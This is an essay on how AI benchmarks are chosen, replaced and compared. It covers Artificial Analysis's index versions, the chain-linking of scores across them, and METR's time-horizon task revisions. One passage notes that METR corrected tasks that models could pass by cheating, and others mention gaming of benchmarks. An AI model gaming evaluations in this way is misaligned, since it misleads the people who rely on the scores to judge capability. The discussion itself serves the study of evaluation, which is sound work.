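Funders have shaped benchmarks from early on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, machine learning benchmarks were used to make funding decisions before they became the field's main method. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives an example from 1987, when the US defence research agency DARPA introduced its first benchmark for turning speech into text. The most advanced AI systems did no better on it than simple statistical methods, and the magazine says this helped bring on a long decline in AI funding. It credits another benchmark, the image collection ImageNet, with reversing the decline in 2012, when a neural network easily beat all other methods. The magazine may be attributing too much to two tests, but both clearly gave funders a reason to move their money.

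Customers now want to know whether a model can do their own work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement featured tests by its customers Cognition (programming), Hebbia (finance) and IMC (trading analysis). Independent testers have responded to the same demand. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Artificial Analysis's composite index and the tests run by its competitor Vals AI as collections of economically useful tasks.

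Governments and safety researchers ask about abilities that could cause harm. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards against hacking than Fable 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme in which it works with the US government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on hacking tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which help assess a risk that MMLU doesn't measure.

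People can start asking these questions before good tests exist. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates models before their release, examined how well Claude Mythos 5.2 does AI research. It judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. It could hardly have waited for a benchmark with several years of scores, because models had only recently become good enough at AI research for anyone to need one.

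### How quickly the tests change

The 61 developer documents that Akhtar and colleagues surveyed reported results on 190 benchmarks, or about three different benchmarks per document. The researchers don't report how many of the 190 appeared in at least five documents. Their final sample included at most 60 of the 190, so they excluded at least 130. But they also removed benchmarks for reasons other than infrequent use, so many of the 130 may have met that threshold.

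A more recent launch gives a rough idea of the turnover, since seven of the benchmarks reported for it are not among the 60 in the survey, which ended a year earlier. Franzen names four from the November 2026 table: FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2, AA-Briefcase and CyScenarioBench. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also discusses Anthropic's results on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval-AA and RoboDojo, a test in which the model controls a simulated two-armed robot.

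The survey's method partly explains that result. New tests were unlikely to meet the five-report rule, and RoboDojo would have been excluded anyway because it uses camera images. Anthropic may also still run many of the older benchmarks, because a launch table has room for only a small share of a company's results. Still, the tests commentators used to judge a leading model in late 2026 were almost all different from those developers had regularly reported over the previous four years.

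Scores may not be comparable over time even when a test keeps its name. Anthropic's June announcement featured Cognition's FrontierCode, where Fable 5 had the highest score of any frontier model. In November, Anthropic reported a score on FrontierCode 2.0. To compare the two scores, a reader would first need to know how the versions differ.

Older research seems to point the other way. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that research was concentrated on few datasets. AIhub's interview with Koch, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), includes their plots of this concentration over time. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 when nearly everyone uses the same one. The concentration fits the finding by Ott and colleagues that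 researchers hardly used many of the benchmarks of that period.

Concentration and rapid turnover can occur together. If ten laboratories all report the same five tests in 2024 and all report five different ones in 2026, concentration is at its maximum in both years, yet no test carries over. Koch and colleagues measured how widely academic researchers shared datasets, whereas the launch tables show how soon companies replace the tests they feature. Sharing tests mostly helps in tracking progress because it makes models comparable, but replacing them quickly interrupts the record.

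### Hardt and Lambert on what benchmarks do to the field

Researchers also work towards benchmarks, so a change of test can change what they build. In DARPA's speech programme, researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Hardt has studied this influence at length. In the summary of his talk *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) called benchmarks the "keystone" that holds the machine learning community together. He has also called them "the mistake that made machine learning".

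He calls them a mistake because of how people used them. In statistical theory, researchers should lock the test questions away, because repeatedly checking a model against the same questions gradually fits the model to them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a text from Hardt's institute, recounts that machine learning researchers instead put the questions on the internet and competed over them for years. By the theory, the scores should have become worthless, yet the field made real progress. The text describes this success as something people noticed in hindsight, without a scientific explanation.

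In the summary of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) also reports critics' arguments that fixed tests narrow the aims of research and encourage gaming. The critics appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people compete to improve it. This supports changing tests regularly. But the history in the institute's text suggests that years of public use don't automatically ruin a benchmark, which supports keeping them longer. How long a particular test should stay in use depends on whether models' gains on it also appear on fresh questions.

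Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that creating a meaningful benchmark for the most capable models is harder than raising a score on one. Developers know how to raise scores, which he calls "hill-climbing", although it is expensive. Benchmark makers have no comparably clear method. Lambert was writing about a new version of Artificial Analysis's index, and he thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

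If Lambert is right, good new tests will be scarce and developers will quickly focus on each one that appears. That would help explain why even carefully made benchmarks don't stay useful for long, and it would also give evaluators a practical reason to test new abilities. Writing a mathematics problem that the best models can't solve now takes rare expertise, but an ordinary task may be hard enough in an area where models are still weak.

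### When moving on is justified

The best argument for moving is that old tests can't detect new abilities. Harder exam questions would not have revealed either of the following results. In one of Anthropic's June evaluations, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic's most capable models did better than specialized protein models without having been trained for the task. The same skill could help researchers deliver gene therapies or help someone design a dangerous virus. On RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

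A broad average can also rank models against each other without showing whether any of them can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The argument against moving is that abilities that are unsolved but out of fashion go unmeasured. In Akhtar and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 60 benchmarks were not highly saturated, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This problem matters as much as it did when the test was new, but progress on it attracts little attention in a launch announcement. Languages other than English may also be neglected. The researchers had to search the literature for more multilingual tests,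 which suggests that too few appeared regularly in developers' reports.

Some of the 31 benchmarks may have saturated since the survey, because models have improved. A gap between the top models' scores can come from faulty questions or different harnesses, in which case the test may have little left to measure. But if a test still separated the best models when developers stopped reporting it, they can't have dropped it because of saturation.

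The Remote Labor Index supports parts of both arguments. On AA-Briefcase's head-to-head ranking, Opus 5.5 had 1,800 points and Fable 5.2 had 1,785. If the points work like chess ratings, Opus would win about 52% of the comparisons, which is nearly a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable scored about twice as high as Opus, and Mowshowitz considers this result alone enough to show that Fable can handle previously impossible tasks. An evaluator who had only the AA-Briefcase ranking would therefore have missed a large advance.

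But the test that revealed the advance was already a year old. When it was introduced, even the best agent failed nearly every project. This is a reason to create tests for new abilities early, while models still fail them, and to keep using those tests.

Most of the reasons for adopting new tests are compatible with continuing to run the old ones. Question-and-answer tests cost little to run, so old and new ones compete for attention and for space in the results table at a model's launch. The choice is harder for agentic tests, because a few hundred tasks at FrontierCode's highest effort setting would cost well over $10,000 per model.

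Safeguards can also make new scores on a test less comparable with old ones, even while evaluators keep running it. Fable 5 passes requests on some sensitive subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly on science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, so its score for Fable 5 is partly a score for Opus 4.8. Vals AI published two sets of scores and gave Fable 5 credit for the older model's answers in only one.

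## What happens to an index when its tests are replaced?

When the publisher of a composite index replaces old tests with harder ones, every model's score can fall at once. This happened in January 2026 to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose top score dropped from 73 to about 50. Artificial Analysis publishes a version history showing when each test was added or removed. Between version 3.0 (September 2025) and version 5.0 (October 2026), the company removed or replaced all ten original tests.

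### What happened to the ten tests

Aigazine, an AI news site, listed nine of the ten tests in version 3.0. The tenth is τ²-Bench Telecom, which Artificial Analysis added in that version, according to the version history.

| Test in version 3.0 | Content | Left in version | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 4.0 | none |
| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | 4.0 | none |
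| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 4.0 | none |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 4.1 | none |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | computer tasks through a command line | 4.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, then 4.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | customer service | 4.1 | τ³-Banking, then AutomationBench-AA |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 4.2 | none |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 5.0 | none |
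| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 5.0 | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level questions | 5.0 | HLE-Diamond |

Some replacement tests are closer to the originals than others. HLE-Diamond is a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, but AutomationBench-AA tests work across business applications and has little to do with customer service, the subject of the test it replaced.

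Newer tests didn't last much longer. Version 4.0 added GDPval-AA (office tasks from 44 occupations), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers) and CritPt (research-level physics). By October, the index no longer included GDPval-AA and used only revised forms of the other two. Each of the nine tests in version 5.0 first appeared in the index in its current form in September 2026 or later.

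Artificial Analysis can keep running a test separately after removing it from the index, so the test's record can continue. IFBench and GPQA Diamond are the only two of the original ten tests that the company has said it would keep running. It removed both because they were saturated, so new results on them reveal little about the best models.

The next table gives the main changes from version 4.0 onwards. The weights are for agents, coding, science and general abilities, in that order.

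| Version | Additions and upgrades | Removals without a successor | Weights (%) | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | room for scores to rise; real-world use |
| 4.1, June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench | 34, 24, 24, 18 | more agentic work; better separation of frontier models |
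| 4.1.1, August | new graders, updated τ³-Banking | none | same | more reliable grading |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AA-LCR v1.1 | GPQA Diamond | 30, 20, 20, 30 | keeping pace with the frontier; less gaming |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | none | same | realism; private tests; less saturation |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | 25, 25, 25, 25 | real-world use; more private tests |
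| 5.0.1, November | regraded CritPt v2 | none | same | more robust grading |

The category weights hide most of the shift towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The "Agents" category, renamed "Knowledge Work" in version 5.0, has the same 25% weight as in January, but the coding and science categories now also consist mostly of agentic tests. In version 3.0, only two of the ten tests were agentic. Counted test by test, agentic work made up 50% of version 4.1, 40% of versions 4.2 and 4.3, and 70% of version 5.0.

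### New graders, ratings and limits

Replacing a test's grader can affect scores even when the questions stay the same. Several tests in the index use a language model as grader, and developers eventually withdraw their old models. During version 4.0, Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders of AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA for this reason. In August it replaced three more graders by choice, picking GPT-5.6 Luna because its verdicts agreed well with human judgement.

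Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' index scores changed by less than a point after the August update, which also included a new version of τ³-Banking. The largest change was Muse Spark 1.2's gain of 2.7 points. This was much smaller than the January drop, but larger than the gap between first and second place in several versions of the index.

Elo ratings bring a different problem. They come from head-to-head comparisons, and only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted result. The level of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and the evaluator has to set it by giving a reference model or group a fixed rating. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human expert performance on GDPval-AA at 1000. Claude Opus 4.8's rating fell from 1890 in early June to 1638, and GPT-5.5's fell from 1769 to 1531. The gap between them also shrank, from 121 points to 107, because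 the company had changed the judges, the software environment and the turn limit at the same time. In September it changed the reference again, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

A new reference point for a test's ratings can shift every model's index score. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a 15% weight. If a new reference point lowered every rating by 250 points, about as much as the GDPval-AA change did, every model would lose 1.9 points on the index. To limit such shifts, the company freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index.

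Artificial Analysis also relaxed several limits. Models on GDPval-AA now get 250 turns instead of 100. SciCode programs can now run for 300 seconds instead of 60, because slow but correct code had been failing. The company also corrected the answer keys for 16 of AA-LCR's 100 questions. Under the old keys, a model that answered every question correctly could have lost up to 16 points on that test, or about one point on the June index.

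CritPt illustrates how such changes can obscure real progress. The best score rose from 11.5% in January, by GPT-5.2, to 72% in October, by GPT-6 Astra. Between those dates, the test's makers corrected errors and Artificial Analysis gave models a tool for running code, both of which could raise scores. Artificial Analysis also removed the 30 questions (out of 70) that seven frontier models solved every time, which lowers scores. A model that solved all 30 of those questions and 72% of the rest would score 84% on the full set. GPT-6 Astra is surely much better at physics than GPT-5.2, but the 60.5-point difference in their scores doesn't measure how much better.

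### The same models under two versions

Many models have scores on more than one version, which show the effect of the changes directly. The figures for version 3.0 come from Aigazine and those for the launch of version 4.0 from The Decoder. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 7 June, has scores from just before version 4.1. Willison (2026) recorded two August scores in a blog post. The rest come from Artificial Analysis's own announcements, including those for version 5.0 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and version 4.3.

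| Model | Versions | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |
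| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 to 5.0 | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.3 to 5.0 | at least 42 | 32 | −10 or more |

These changes don't measure whether a model improved. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell by almost 28 points between June and September, to 26 on version 4.3, although the model had not become worse.

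It is therefore a mistake to subtract scores across versions. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 in August, but scored 51 when Artificial Analysis tested it on version 4.3 in September. In November, Anthropic's page on Claude Fable 5.2 gave that model 65 on version 5. Subtracting Opus 5's August score from that 65 gives a gain of two points, which wrongly suggests that progress had almost stopped.

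The changes also differ a lot between models, so applying the same correction to every model's score in a new version would not be enough. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%. Chance might explain why Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.2, but it is very unlikely to explain why MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost more than twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Different effort settings could account for part of that larger gap, but MEO Advisors' table doesn't list them.

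Replacing tests also changes conclusions about groups of models. On version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one that its developer lets anyone download) was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5.0 it was 12 points behind, and the best one whose weights were already available was 26 points behind. The gap grew because the new tests put more weight on tasks that open-weight models were already worse at, such as scientific research through a command line. Both versions' results are valid, but they measure slightly different things, so a chart that joined them would wrongly show a sudden decline in open-weight models.

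Even the measured gain from one model to its successor depends on the version of the index. In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, released the same month, the difference was 6 points. Astra's 19.2-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed 1.9 of those 6 points.

### How chain-linking would work

Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer price indices. As people change what they buy, the office has to update the basket of goods whose prices it tracks. The new basket may cost more than the old one just because it contains different goods, which isn't inflation. The usual solution is chain-linking. The office prices both baskets in the same period, called the overlap, and then extends the old series using only the percentage change in the new basket's price after that period.

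Suppose the index has risen from 100 to 110 on the old basket, and in the overlap month the new basket costs $200. A year later the new basket costs $210, an increase of 5%. The linked index is

110 × 210 / 200 = 115.5.

The difference in cost between the two baskets never enters the calculation.

For an AI index, the overlap consists of models with scores on both versions. An analyst would count only the gains that later models make over such a linking model on the new version. The published scores are enough to do this roughly for the best models since January:

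| Version | Linking model | Later leader | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 50 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4 | 11.4 |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 7 |
| 4.3 | Claude Opus 5, 51 | GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 2 |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 8 |

The gains add up to about 28 points, but the published top score fell from 73 to 65 over the same period. The last two rows also give a better comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which differ by about 10 points instead of 2.

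The direction of change in this linked series is much more trustworthy than its size. Adding 28 points to the original 73 gives 101, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The result can serve as an index number, but it isn't an estimate of what Fable 5.2 would score on version 3.0. Adding points also assumes that a point is worth the same on every version, although a point on a harder test may take a larger improvement. Linking by percentages, as statistical offices do for prices, instead assumes that a rise from 50 to 55 means as much as one from 60 to 66. Percentages are meaningful for prices because prices have a natural zero and a common unit, which benchmark scores lack. The linked score rises by 64% when linked by percentages, compared with 39% when the points are added.

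### Where the links break

A price index needs one overlap figure, the cost of the whole basket. An AI index has a different overlap figure for every model, and the result can depend on which one is used. In the calculation above, GPT-6 Astra links versions 4.3 and 5.0. If GLM-5.3 were the link instead, Claude Opus 5's score of 51 would convert to 41 or less on version 5.0, and Fable 5.2 would lead Opus 5 by at least 24 points instead of 10. Astra is the better link for comparing leading models because its score on version 4.3 was close to that of Opus 5. A series for open-weight models would need a link like GLM-5.3, but comparing the two series would then no longer measure the gap between open and closed models.

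Linking fails more completely when models swap ranks. Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on version 3.0 and one point behind on version 4.0. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in early June and two points behind on version 4.1. A conversion from old scores to new ones can reproduce such a reversal only if it sometimes gives the model with the higher old score a lower new one. Most of the reversals are small, and some may be noise. But if the new tests measure different abilities, reversals are to be expected, and the linked series does not track any single quantity.

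The overlap between versions may also be small. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, matched 87 of its entries to pages on the Artificial Analysis site. On 2 November, six days after version 5.0 launched, only 15 of them had a total score on it. Raschka stores the scores from each version separately, because differences between them may come from the tests as well as the models.

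Running more old models would widen the overlap, but it would be expensive. One run of version 4.0 with GPT-5.2 cost $2,322, according to The Decoder, and the tests have since become more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's average cost per task rose from $3.26 on version 4.3 to $6.24 on version 5.0. Some models also become unavailable. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 at its launch in June, when nobody could use the model. An evaluator who waits too long may have no way to run last year's model, whereas a statistical office can usually still find last year's goods in the shops during the overlap.

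Stable rankings don't guarantee that a linked series measures the trend reliably. Artificial Analysis said in August that rankings were "largely consistent" after its update, which is what someone choosing a model needs to know. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that a trend can change a great deal while rankings hardly change. Zhu built a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Prices fell about 10% a year when Zhu followed each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and about 52% a year after adjustment for the quality of the models on sale.

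Zhu then left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of models stayed almost identical, with an agreement of 0.998, but the adjusted index's annual price change moved by 0.49 log points, about two thirds of its original 0.73. Removing the benchmarks barely changed the order of the models, but it did change the distances between them, which the trend depends on. Anyone who links two versions of an index would therefore have to compare the distances between models as well as their order.

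### Why Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index

The company argues that an index should help people choose between the models they can use today. In September it wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during several major launches. It then decided that models were improving too fast to wait for version 5.0, and released parts of the planned update early. It said a delay would have made the index less relevant and useful.

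The June update supports this argument. Claude Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 4 points just before the update and by 10 points just after it. The new tests separated the two models more clearly, and a customer choosing between them had little need to compare their scores with January's. Frequent changes also let the company raise the share of the index that relies on private questions or answers, from 40% in version 4.2 to 60% in version 5.0. Keeping the old public tests would have preserved the scale, but developers could have kept tuning their models to those tests.

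The argument is weaker for the index's other use, which Artificial Analysis still described in June as "tracking AI progress." After an update, the company replaces the old scores with scores on the new version. This keeps the current ranking consistent, but a reader who returns a month later may find a different score for the same model. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists GPT-5.2 at 51 on version 4.0, for instance, while The Decoder lists it at 50. Anyone studying progress has to record the version and date with every score.

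In October, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index uses a statistical model to put old and new models on one scale. *AIトレンド*, an earlier Japanese edition of the company's trends page, plotted progress over time with version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. The current page, *AI Trends*, uses the Progress Index for those charts and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing today's leading models.

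## Can the speed of AI progress be measured while the tasks change?

METR tries to avoid the breaks that affect composite indices by measuring AI ability in human working time instead of points. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR can add harder tasks without changing the unit, which should let it follow progress for many years. So far, this method has given more stable estimates of the long-run trend than of recent progress. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2019 barely changed, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

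### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. To time a task, METR pays professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of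 AI time horizons*.

Each model then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

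METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 in the original data. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, and their success rate can vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

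### Why human time should outlast a single test

A score of 80% means little unless you know the test, and it can rise by at most 20 more points. Working time has no upper limit, and people understand it without knowing the tasks. When models master hour-long tasks, METR can add day-long ones and plot the results on the same axis. Very weak and very strong models can also appear on one chart. GPT-2's horizon was probably a few seconds at most, and today's best models have horizons of more than a day.

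Time horizons can be compared across revisions only if a new four-hour task is about as hard for models as the old four-hour tasks. Matching the time people need doesn't guarantee this. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen than on software tasks. In some fields, human time hardly predicts whether models succeed. METR's 2025 comparison excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

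### The January 2026 revision

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR revised its task suite by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description or human completion time of 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, carried over unchanged. Most of the corrections dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of them.

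METR also switched its harness to Inspect, which was developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The switch seems to have had little effect on the measured horizons. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both (116 and 119 minutes for OpenAI's o3, for example).

Only 14 of the 33 models in the old series got a new estimate. METR skipped some because they had never been near the frontier, and others, such as GPT-3, because they would have needed major changes to the harness. Some were no longer available. METR ran o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but had to use the old harness. Each withdrawal leaves fewer old models that could link one suite to the next. Open-weight models don't have this problem, but most record-setting models aren't open-weight.

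The table shows seven models with estimates on both suites. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
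| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Older models scored lower on the new suite than on the old one, and newer models scored higher, so the trend between them became steeper. GPT-4 seemed to improve by more than half between its March and November versions on the old suite, but hardly at all on the new one.

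### Two growth rates from the same two models

GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the old suite, its horizon is about 16 times as long as GPT-4's (138 / 8.5). That is about four doublings, or one every 5.2 months. On the new suite, the ratio for the same two models is about 59 (214 / 3.6), which is nearly six doublings, or one every 3.6 months. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the difference between the two ratios comes from the new suite's lower estimate for GPT-4, and one third from its higher estimate for GPT-5.

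This example uses only two models, and both estimates have wide confidence intervals. Based on the ends of the new suite's intervals, GPT-5's horizon could be from 16 to 300 times GPT-4's, which would mean a doubling time from 5.3 months down to 2.6 months. Those extremes are unlikely, because both estimates would have to be far off in opposite directions.

METR's own trends use more models and changed less. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. The new figure is within the old confidence interval (129 to 211 days), but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

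The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days under both versions. One reason is that METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones, so the early end of the line couldn't move. The period is also so long that changes at the recent end have little effect. Assuming GPT-2 had a three-second horizon in February 2019, the average doubling time is 198 days if Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025, and 196 days if it reached 320 minutes. A lower estimate for GPT-4 hardly tilts the line because GPT-4 comes in the middle of the period, but it makes a trend that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 steeper.

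The choice of period can affect the measured growth rate more than the choice of suite. After the revision, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But the old suite already showed growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days. The new suite gives a doubling time of 89 days for the same period, or about seventeenfold a year.

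METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, and therefore "reflect a slightly different underlying trend". It still considers the new suite better overall and worth the change, which is reasonable given that the old suite was running out of hard tasks. But some of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may come from the selection of tasks.

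### When the suite ran out of hard tasks

Within weeks of the revision, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the top of the new suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers almost 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered that much too low.

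The interval is so wide because none of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. To locate the 50% point accurately, METR needs many tasks the model fails as well as many it solves. Without enough failures, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

Alexander Barry examined this dependence in a March 2026 note for METR. In one test, he changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry also reported that METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and that the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

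A handful of tasks had an even larger effect. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from five machine learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization.

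Errors in the human times probably raise the highest estimates too. Barry found that an expert's guess at a task's length was within a factor of four of the measured time in 80% of cases. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high. Correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though he considers that correction very uncertain. He thinks the choice of tasks is still a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

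In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original chart ended there.

### The cost of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of writing the tasks. METR normally collects about four human attempts per task, which would double the hours, and failed attempts don't produce a usable time.

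The human work required also grows as models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach tasks four times as long as their current horizon in only about seven months. The next set of tasks would have to be four times as long again, and the same number of them would take four times as many hours of human work. Kwa writes that METR did the least work it could to get a reliable result, because writing and timing tasks were both expensive. This helps explain why most of the long tasks have estimated times.

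### The November 2026 update

METR published its next estimates on 20 November, using new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers.

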